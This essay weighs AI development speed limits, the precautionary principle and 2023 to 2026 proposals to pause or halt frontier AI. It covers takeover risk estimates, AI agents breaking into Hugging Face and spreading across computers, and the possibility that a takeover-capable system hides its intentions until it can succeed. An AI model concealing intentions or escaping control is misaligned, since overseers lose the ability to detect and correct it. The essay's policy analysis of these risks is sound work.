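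The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company could not avoid the rule by making many small upgrades and declaring each too minor to count. A fingerprint proves which model the auditor registered and when, but not what people did with it. Some research serves both safety and capabilities, and a researcher could describe capabilities work as safety work. The embedded evaluators would have to catch this from logs and interviews.

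A secret model is even harder to detect. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* notes that companies can currently rule out extremely rapid progress at a rival because they know roughly how much computing power it has. If better software alone can drive rapid progress, that check fails in the situation the speed limit is meant to prevent.

According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when a company releases the model to the public, so everyone could see when it began. Patel argues that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model should certainly not use it to build a stronger one. This rule would be much stricter for Anthropic than Amodei's, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its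 misuse filters improve. Under Patel's rule, it could not use those models for capabilities research until general release resumed. The rule might also push a company to release a dangerous model early to start the waiting period.

### If rivals do not wait

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a problem in game theory in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if they all held back. The temptation to press on grows with the length of the wait. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, a company that waits alone loses 28 days over six generations under a 14-day rule and 120 days under a 60-day rule. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited alone could therefore keep its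 lead under the 14-day rule but might lose it under the 60-day rule.

This may explain why Anthropic adopted 14 days and left the rest to legislation. Häggström rejects the reasoning, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei answers that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice by example. Giansiracusa said in June that there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. According to Parekh, Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September, as did Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The endorsements did not commit any of them to a waiting period, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

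An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of it if China did not slow down. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect the lead, and Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Westover adds that much Chinese progress comes from following American work. If so, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, and the lead would shrink by less than 126 days.

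## Ruin and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is stricter than a speed limit, which lets developers build the next model after a wait. In its strong form, nobody should take an action that might do very serious harm until there is good evidence that it is safe. *The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb et al., 2014) gave this idea a mathematical basis. Taleb wrote the paper with the philosopher Rupert Read and three specialists in mathematics and complex systems, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. They discuss genetically modified crops and nuclear power but not AI. They say the argument is meant for black swans, so it has to work even if no warning comes.

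### Local harm and ruin

The argument begins with how harm spreads. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2023), Taleb said that a death from Covid raises the neighbours' risk, whereas a drowning in a swimming pool does not. Taleb and his co-authors accept cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, which officials can estimate from past data. The method multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and adds up the results.

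They reject it for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Suppose 1,024 gamblers each bet everything they have on ten coin tosses in a row, and each toss either triples their money or takes all of it. On average they end up with about 58 times what they started with, but only because one gambler has 59,049 times as much. The other 1,023 have nothing. A civilisation plays only once, so an average over many gamblers is little use to it.

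Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. Any nonzero probability of ruin then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can offset.

### Repeated exposure

A small risk also grows if people keep taking it. If each exposure carries a probability $p$ of ruin, the probability of ruin at some point in $n$ exposures is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each exposure carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over 100 independent exposures is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

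That conclusion assumes that $p$ stays constant and that the exposures are independent. If $p$ changes, the formula becomes $1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$, which can give a very different result.

| Risk per exposure, starting at 1% | Ruin within 10 exposures | Ruin within 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 2% | 2% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 6% | 10% |
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 63% |
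| Rises by a tenth each time | 15% | 100% |

If people learn fast enough from each exposure, the total risk levels off and ruin is never inevitable. If each new AI model is more dangerous than the last and safety methods don't keep up, the bottom row is the better guide. Because the formula counts exposures rather than years, slower development spreads the same risk over a longer period, unless developers use the time to lower $p$, as Amodei hopes they will.

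The risks of separate uses aren't independent when nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that it is harmless and an even chance that each use carries a 2% risk of ruin. The first use again has a 1% risk on average, but the risk over 100 uses is 43%, and no number of uses can raise it above 50%. A hundred safe uses would reduce the chance that the technology is dangerous from 50% to 12%. Those safe uses wouldn't provide the same reassurance about a new model with abilities that no earlier model had.

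### Past safety and the burden of proof

A good safety record is weak evidence when disasters are rare. If each trial had a 3% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials unharmed. Ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 safe trials. The 2014 paper compares relying on a short record to playing Russian roulette. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that a leading researcher used the same image for competition between AI companies.

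Fat tails make the record even less informative. In a fat-tailed distribution, the largest events account for much of the total harm. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, for example, the nine or so events in 10,000 that fall between sizes 1,000 and 10,000 together do as much harm, on average, as the 9,000 between 1 and 10. Yet a record of 100 events has a 90% chance of including none above 1,000. Taleb and his co-authors cite the calm decades before the 2008 financial crisis, which misled people who relied on historical data.

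Taleb and his co-authors conclude that whoever proposes a potentially ruinous action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. This is much stricter than the Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, which says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Taleb gave Tim Ferriss the example of an airline that isn't sure how skilled its pilot is. A sensible passenger would refuse to board even with no evidence that the pilot is bad.

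For the same reason, doubts about a forecast can justify more caution. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and ruin lies three standard deviations below the average, which gives it a probability of 0.13%. If the forecast is half as precise as we thought, the standard deviation doubles, so ruin is 1.5 standard deviations away and its probability is 6.7%. This is a reply to critics who call the forecast imprecise, but not to those who think it is biased towards disaster, because correcting that bias would move the whole curve away from ruin.

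### Crops, reactors and AI

The paper applies the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects are mostly regional and scientists have studied them extensively. A country can also build many small reactors, which are unlikely to fail together. The principle would apply only if nuclear power grew large enough to threaten more than local harm. Ferriss heard that Read disputes this conclusion. The paper discloses that an American nuclear industry association paid Taleb for lecturing in 2011.

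Modified crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then remove the new genes. In 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans, so a hidden flaw could affect much of the food supply at once. According to the paper, traditional breeding is safer because it changes plants slowly and in one place at a time, so harmful varieties tend to die out before they spread.

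These tests give different results for different uses of AI. A model that misreads one patient's scan does local harm, and a hospital can compare its error rate with that of doctors. If thousands of hospitals use the same model, they share its flaws, like fields planted with a single crop. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall weights it has published. Agents that can take over other computers, like the swarm Amodei fears, come closest to the paper's description of modified crops because they could spread without anyone's permission.

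But harm can spread everywhere without being ruinous. The world could recover, for example, from hundreds of billions of dollars of damage to its computers. Anyone applying the precautionary principle to AI also has to argue that AI might kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. The paper's case against genetically modified crops is incomplete in the same way, since it shows how the crops spread but not how they would lead to ruin.

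Taleb was not worried about AI in 2023. The week an open letter called for a halt to advanced AI, an interviewer asked him whether AI might eliminate life on Earth. "I don't think so," he replied in *Nassim Taleb on What Everyone Gets Wrong About Being Antifragile*. He described AI as a statistical device with the usual defects, and saw nothing spreading the way a virus does in a pandemic. He added that AI was not yet running anything consequential, such as traffic lights, and that "when AI starts running these things, then we'll talk about it".

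AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which looks closer to Taleb's condition, but his later remarks concern investment. In February 2026 he warned that a few companies accounted for too much of the AI stock rally and that software companies could go bankrupt, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. In October he said that the pioneers of a new technology rarely make the profits (InternetUA, 2026). He proposes no AI safety policy in these remarks, so applying the 2014 argument to AI is others' inference, not his position.

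### Danger on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution can rule out every option, because each one, including doing nothing, creates some risk. He writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the principle "leads in no direction at all". For example, a ban on rice modified to supply vitamin A protects the ecosystem from an unknown danger but may leave some children without the vitamin.

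Taleb and his co-authors reply that their version of the principle applies only to risks of ruin. Crossing the road can kill a pedestrian but not humanity, so the principle does not forbid it. This answers Sunstein's objection when only one of the options could be ruinous. They would supply the vitamin in other ways, such as adding it to ordinary food. Accepting a ruinous technology to relieve hunger, they say, is like playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

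The reply fails if delay could be ruinous too. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach considers a world without advanced AI the greater danger, according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. He lists climate change and supervolcanoes among the other threats. If both choices have an infinite expected loss, the calculation can't rank them, and the only way to choose is to compare probabilities.

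Suppose advanced AI would remove other risks of ruin amounting to $b$ a year. A delay of $d$ years is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about $b \times d$. If $b$ is 0.1%, a ten-year delay has to lower that risk by more than about one percentage point. Someone who accepts Bach's view will choose a high $b$, while someone who doubts that AI would prevent other disasters will choose a value near zero.

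Taleb reasoned in a similar way about Covid vaccines. When Ferriss asked whether precaution also counted against a new vaccine, Taleb said that people had to compare its risk with that of the disease. He was sceptical at first and waited until about a billion people had received a dose. A developer can't gather that kind of evidence about an AI system that might cause ruin the first time it fails.

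### Very small probabilities

Treating ruin as infinitely bad creates another difficulty, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of it then has the same expected loss as a 50% chance. A regulator would have no reason to prefer a policy that cuts the risk from 50% to 1%, and any far-fetched story about the end of the world could override every ordinary concern.

The paper does not apply its own mathematics this strictly. For example, it treats the risk from ordinary natural variation as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of such changes. It also argues that we need not guard against the Loch Ness monster, because the monster could harm only visitors to Loch Ness. That argument would not work against an equally unsupported story about a monster that could destroy the world.

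Treating ruin as a large but finite loss avoids the problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies a rule of this kind to AI: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. If a society ignores a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 lives, the same standard would let it ignore a one-in-eight-billion chance of losing eight billion. Counting future generations would make the limit stricter. We can use this rule to rank policies by how much they reduce the risk, but somebody has to estimate the probability.

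### How plausible the danger must be

The 2014 paper tries to avoid such estimates by considering only whether harm can spread through a system. This requires less foresight than a capability threshold, because nobody has to predict when the disaster would happen or which test would reveal it. But the principle applies only to a "suspected" or "genuine" risk, so someone still has to separate plausible dangers from invented ones.

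In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They note that scientists disagree on its probability but generally accept that it isn't zero. A nonzero probability is too low a threshold by itself, since hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero. Their case is stronger where they describe how people might lose control of an AI system, because critics can examine each step.

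A higher bar for precaution can be hard to apply. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) considers a rule that would protect any AI system with a significant probability of being able to feel. If we can't tell whether a system meets that threshold, we can't apply the rule with confidence. The same applies to a rule against AI systems with a significant probability of causing ruin. Precaution therefore requires a judgement about whether disaster could happen, even though it doesn't require predicting when.

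### Sunstein's alternative

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) also recommends guarding against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even at a low probability. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And risk, where we know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where we don't.

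This version treats precaution as insurance. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do against terrorism. But just as a buyer of insurance considers the premium, a regulator would have to consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. The proposal is less decisive than the 2014 rule, but it can guide a choice when both options are dangerous.

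Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends buying an "option" when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is. This means giving something up now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Withholding a model's weights is an example, because the company can still publish them later but couldn't take them back after release.

Suppose that waiting a year deprives society of 3 units of benefit, and that there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm. If tests during the year have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, waiting prevents 25 units of expected harm. If they have only a 5% chance, it prevents 2.5 units, which is less than the benefit lost. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a warning is likely enough to arrive during the wait. A lasting limit on how far harm can spread is more useful against a black swan, which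 is unlikely to give such a warning.

### Limits on scale and the case for a halt

Taleb and his co-authors recommend barriers that keep failures local, and careful study of possible global harm where such barriers can't be built. For AI, this supports limits on how many copies of an agent can run, what they can control and how freely they can communicate. It also supports using different models in different power grids and banks, so that one flaw can't disable them all. None of these measures requires a forecast of when disaster would happen. They would also help with lesser failures, so they'd be of some use even if AI could never cause ruin.

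The paper argues that removing a source of danger is better than adding a countermeasure, because countermeasures have side effects. This argument counts against plans to build a powerful AI system to defend against other AI systems.

The case for a general halt to training stronger models requires more premises. Training would have to expose the world to ruin even if the company never released the model, and barriers would have to fail to contain the danger. If both are true, the 2014 rule forbids training, but the paper provides no evidence for either. Supporters also need to show that a halt would not create a comparable danger, whether from disasters that AI could have prevented or from developers who carried on in secret. Enforcing a halt worldwide might require new institutions, which could have side effects.

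The burden of proof also affects how long a halt would last. Taleb and his co-authors argue that controlled experiments can't reveal every effect of a new technology on a complex system. If so, developers might never be able to show with near-certainty that a powerful AI system is safe, and a precautionary halt could become permanent.

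## What proposals to pause or halt AI assume about the future

Most people who want to stop AI development argue less from the mathematics of ruin than from their expectations about how soon dangerous systems could arrive, whether anyone would notice in time, and what rivals would do during a stop. A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing frontier models, and a halt is a stop with no set end. Four proposals made between 2023 and 2026 differ widely in their terms, largely because they rest on different expectations.

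### Four proposals and their terms

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The letter warned of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's 2026 review of research on existential risk from AI). The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to stop, but the companies continued training.

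The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty for a far longer stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. They would also ban research that makes progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

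Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before negotiating a treaty, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. His examples of a suitable deal include MIRI's draft and his own group's scenario, *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, all AI research becomes public, and the world deliberately adopts "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on nuclear deterrence.

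Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that companies should stop at once, whatever their competitors do.

| | 2023 letter | MIRI draft | AI Futures Project | Häggström |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | AI research and development | Building AI that might kill everyone |
| Trigger | None, starts at once | Agreement between the US and China | None, starts as soon as possible | None, starts at once |
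| Duration | At least six months | Possibly decades | Until a deal, which then slows AI for years | No set end |
| Exit condition | Shared safety protocols | A proven science of alignment and a monitored global project | High confidence in safe methods, or China's refusal to negotiate | None given |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, then government moratorium | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions and, if needed, disruption | Verified treaty and mutual deterrence | The companies' own sense of duty |

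None of the four proposals makes a pause or halt conditional on a test result, which is their main difference from if-then commitments. The 2023 letter's proposal for a six-month pause assumes that experts can write adequate protocols quickly. Companies did write the first if-then commitments in about that time, without pausing. MIRI's proposal, which would last decades, assumes that the underlying scientific problem may be very hard.

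### Pauses that rest on a short forecast

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview published on 16 November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's odds of disaster as 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If those odds apply to a superintelligence built within the year, the one-year risk at full speed is about one in six, which fits Christiano's statement that it would be significantly more than 10%.

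He proposes a pause narrower than a halt, in which companies would stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks that protection would take at least months and possibly 6 to 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He wants a pause as well as better security because the security may take a year to build and the danger may be less than a year away. If superintelligence were ten years off, companies could fix their security while continuing their research.

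Christiano bases the forecast partly on hundreds of mathematical results that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month, and partly on METR's study of Anthropic. He admits that few people share his view.

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) bases a campaign strategy on a similar forecast, with a median date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028. Jurkovic thinks avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months, and therefore advises campaigners to lobby the companies and the state of California, turning to the federal government only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months. This is good advice if the date is right. But if superintelligence takes until 2040, campaigners who follow it will have neglected slower work, such as building support for a treaty,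 that would have had time to succeed.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to take until about 2040 to automate all work. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI research will feed on itself and produce an explosion of progress within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and the episode's headline gives the political reason that people would still not understand what is at stake. His lower probability would not be much of an objection by itself, because if half of all such explosions ended in a takeover, the risk over three years would still be 5 to 10%. But Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well powerful AI systems would treat people, so Erdil may put the risk lower.

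*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive after 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback when superintelligence takes longer. Christiano's pause does fairly well by this standard, since better security would remain useful for decades. A campaign that advertises a date does worse, because the public might well treat the warning as a false alarm if the date passes without superintelligence. Christiano himself gives a two-in-three chance that a year will pass without it, even if AI development continues at full speed.

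### Pauses that rest on not knowing where danger begins

MIRI's draft would make sense across a wide range of dates for the arrival of superhuman AI. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The reason to act now is that researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, so they set the limit low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the training compute they would allow.

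Proponents of a halt also argue that waiting for clearer signs of danger would make it harder to enforce. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as the training of its successors, which requires more intrusive inspections. A model that could automate AI research might also discover methods efficient enough to make up for a shortage of chips.

MIRI expects a catastrophe of this kind, so strictly it would not be a black swan to MIRI. But the draft treaty prepares for it as one would for a black swan, because its protection has to be in place before any sign of danger appears. The black swan label is an inference from how the treaty would work.

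The draft treaty also relies on a trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds every year. If research continued during the halt, a training run at the limit of $10^{24}$ operations would, after a little over four years, match a run of $10^{26}$ operations at the start. The treaty would also let people keep up to 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites, and this allowance would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. That is the main reason for banning research, a step that Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea.

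They are more worried about breaks in the trend. The invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of progress. A steady threefold improvement would give governments plenty of warning that the treaty was failing, but another invention of that size might give them little.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, applies similar reasoning to the whole debate about AI risk. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for *Time*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects basic disagreements about AI that he doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course. He therefore argues for pausing now.

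Irving's dates are too uncertain to make his argument urgent. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him, superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but progress could also take 10 to 20. His argument depends on the claim that the answers will come too late. If that is true, a government that waits for them has in effect decided to let development continue. But some answers do come early. METR's measurements at Anthropic, for example, changed several prominent forecasts while there was still time to act on them. Irving's claim is more plausible about whether a superintelligent system would stay under control, since nobody can observe such a system before it exists.

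### Häggström's fog argument

When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Häggström compared it to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The driver can barely see a hand held out in front and has no idea where the edge is. After Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. He says the driver has to stop the car in either case.

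The argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Somewhere ahead is a level of AI capability that would lead to an irreversible catastrophe.
2. Developers do not know where that level is, and no sign of it will reach them in time to stop.
3. Continued development moves towards it at any speed.
4. Nothing that developers learn on the way will make it safe to cross.
5. Crossing it would be far worse than anything people lose by stopping.

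Therefore developers should stop, because slowing down only postpones the catastrophe.

Häggström does not state the fourth premise, the one Amodei rejects because he expects slower development to give safety researchers time to lower the risk.

The metaphor shows how much depends on the second premise. On a dry road, an alert driver needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead could therefore stop in time from 50 but not from 85. Only a driver who can see almost nothing has to stop altogether. The right speed for AI development likewise depends on how far ahead developers can see and how quickly they can react.

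The evidence is mixed on whether danger can be seen in advance. Anthropic's long uncertainty about its biological threshold supports Häggström. But the Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage and still alarmed Amodei enough to call for a slowdown. If smaller failures come before large ones, they can warn of the danger ahead. They would not warn of a takeover if the first AI system capable of one hid its intentions until it could succeed.

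Critics also question whether there is a catastrophic tipping point. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of such tipping points. They would prefer regulators to look at how society already uses and depends on AI. However, they searched for papers in September 2024 and left out blogs and reports, where most arguments for a pause appear. Their review is therefore a better guide to the academic literature of that time than to the case Häggström makes now.

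The fog argument does not depend on a short forecast. Häggström gave a talk called "The fog is thick" in April 2026, about half a year before METR published its findings about Anthropic (Häggström, *Crunch Time for Humanity* archive). He added the short forecast in November. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. A week later, *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) said that "monumentally transformative things" might happen within months. Evidence that superintelligence is ten years away would make Häggström's case less urgent, but the driver in the fog would still not know where the edge is.

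### What would justify starting again

A pause would give researchers time to locate the dangerous level, learn how to cross it safely, or show that it does not exist.

If they can do this by studying the models they already have, the argument supports a pause that ends when they succeed. If the only way to learn about dangerous models is to build them, a pause can't produce the missing knowledge, and the argument supports a permanent halt. Häggström gives no condition for restarting, so it is unclear which he is defending. Irving's interview gives some reason to fear that building dangerous models is the only way to learn about them. All the evidence that companies' safety plans work comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and it may not carry over to models that are not.

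Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A single, globally monitored project would then develop AI cautiously. The researchers would build their record on weaker models, so the experts would still have to judge whether it applied to stronger ones. The project could then test that judgement in small steps.

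In Häggström's metaphor, this means stopping the car to fit better headlights, then driving on slowly. Amodei also wants to drive slowly with better headlights, but he would fit them while the car is moving. They disagree about whether developers can foresee danger well enough to keep building AI while they improve that foresight.

### Whether safety work gains from the delay

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Suppose that informative models appear in year 3 and dangerous ones in year 6, which leaves three years for useful research. A one-year pause in year 1 delays both by a year, so researchers still have three years, but the same pause in year 4 delays only the dangerous models and gives researchers four years.

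This is a strong argument against an early pause meant for alignment research. It is weaker against the letter, whose signatories mainly wanted protocols and oversight. Legislatures and security teams need time, and a year in 2023 is as useful to them as a year in 2026. The argument also assumes that someone can recognise when models have become informative but not yet dangerous. Anyone who thinks this period may be short, or that nobody will notice it, has a reason to accept an early pause even if it is less useful than a later one would be.

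People who agree that pausing now would help still disagree about how long the pause should last. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, whereas Lifland thinks researchers need many years, even if AI speeds up their work. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Nobody has solved the problem before, so these estimates aren't based on past cases.

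Companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution during the intelligence explosion. He regards that as a reason to be ready to slow down.

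### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A pause could make the next jump in capability larger. If companies stop training but keep buying chips and improving their methods, the first model they train afterwards can use all the added chips and better methods. Researchers call this an overhang. Anthropic's six-week training delay was a mild example, since its research continued during the delay.

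Suppose that each year the number of chips available for one training run doubles and better methods make each chip three times as effective, in line with the trend Scher and colleagues cite. The table shows the effective computing power that the first run after a pause could use, as a multiple of what the last run before it could use.

| What stops | After six months | After five years |
|---|---|---|
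| Training only | 2.4 | 7,776 |
| Training and research | 1.4 | 32 |
| Training, research and growth in chips | 1 | 1 |

The 2023 letter asked for a pause on training alone, but only for six months, so the jump in capability when training resumed would have been modest. A training pause of several years would be dangerous unless it also covered research, as the longer proposals do. MIRI's draft would still leave an overhang of chips, because factories would keep making them and people would keep using them to run existing models.

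Scher and colleagues think the main danger in this is a breakout, in which a country abandons the agreement and trains a superintelligence on chips it already has. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI systems, and they are optimistic that monitoring and political will would prevent a breakout. An orderly exit is easier to manage, because governments could raise the limit on training gradually. The overhang is most dangerous when a pause collapses, because nobody could then impose a gradual increase.

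### Rivals, theft and verification

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their proposal therefore depends on almost every country joining or submitting to pressure.

Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" in the passage that Lifland quotes, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for deciding this.

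A similar argument applies to competition between companies. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, argues that a leading developer needs its lead to take expensive precautions, and that a pause would let competitors who take more risks overtake it. This argument also relies on a forecast, since Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that the writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign for companies to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander wants to preserve the option for careful companies to race ahead, make their most powerful AI system safer, and release it just before reckless competitors catch up.

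Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is in practice the same as an openly domineering one, because in both the side that calls itself good accelerates. The plan also requires a lot of foresight, since a company would have to know how close its rivals were and recognise the last safe moment to stop building and start fixing. People who accept the fog argument think nobody can know either of these things.

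Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the existence of rivals. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their work on algorithms. If attackers can copy each improvement, a company that races ahead gains a much smaller lead than Decker and Alexander suppose. It also loses the ability to slow down later, because a thief could carry on with the stolen methods.

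Some proposals to pause AI include conditions for resuming. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products, then resume training if no other company follows. This limits the damage if the company is wrong about its rivals. The AI Futures Project proposes a similar exit, under which American developers would resume as slowly as they could if China refused to negotiate. Both exits protect against losing a race, but neither requires AI to have become any safer. If the danger is hard enough to foresee, developers would resume no better able to predict it than when they stopped.

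A longer pause needs verification. Chips are easier to monitor than research, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones and few factories can make them. Governments would still have to find the chips that companies already own, and inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to them. Scher and colleagues expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They concede that their scheme might not survive the discovery of a way to build powerful AI with few chips.

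### Lost benefits and a stop that never ends

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, any long pause would delay cures, and more people would die.

A rough calculation shows how many deaths a delay could allow. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, a ten-year delay would allow the deaths of about 7% of people living today. To save more of them than it let die, the delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by more than seven percentage points, for example from Irving's 50% to below 43%. If AI would prevent only a quarter of the deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by just under two points. These figures leave out people not yet born, and counting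 them would make the case for delay much stronger.

The comparison supports a long pause for someone who accepts Irving's estimate and expects safety research to make progress. If they put the risk at 1% instead, even eliminating it would not make up for a ten-year delay in the second case. Neither calculation applies to a permanent pause, which would lose the benefits rather than delaying them.

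Katja Grace (2026), an AI researcher, doubts that this would happen. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

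Her point about motivation is convincing, since companies and patients would have strong reasons to ask for a restart. But it does not settle who could authorize one, or on what evidence. Under MIRI's draft, a council led by the United States and China would decide, and experts might never agree that superintelligence was safe. The powers to track chips and researchers could also serve an authoritarian government, a danger that Scher and colleagues accept. They answer that continued development could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

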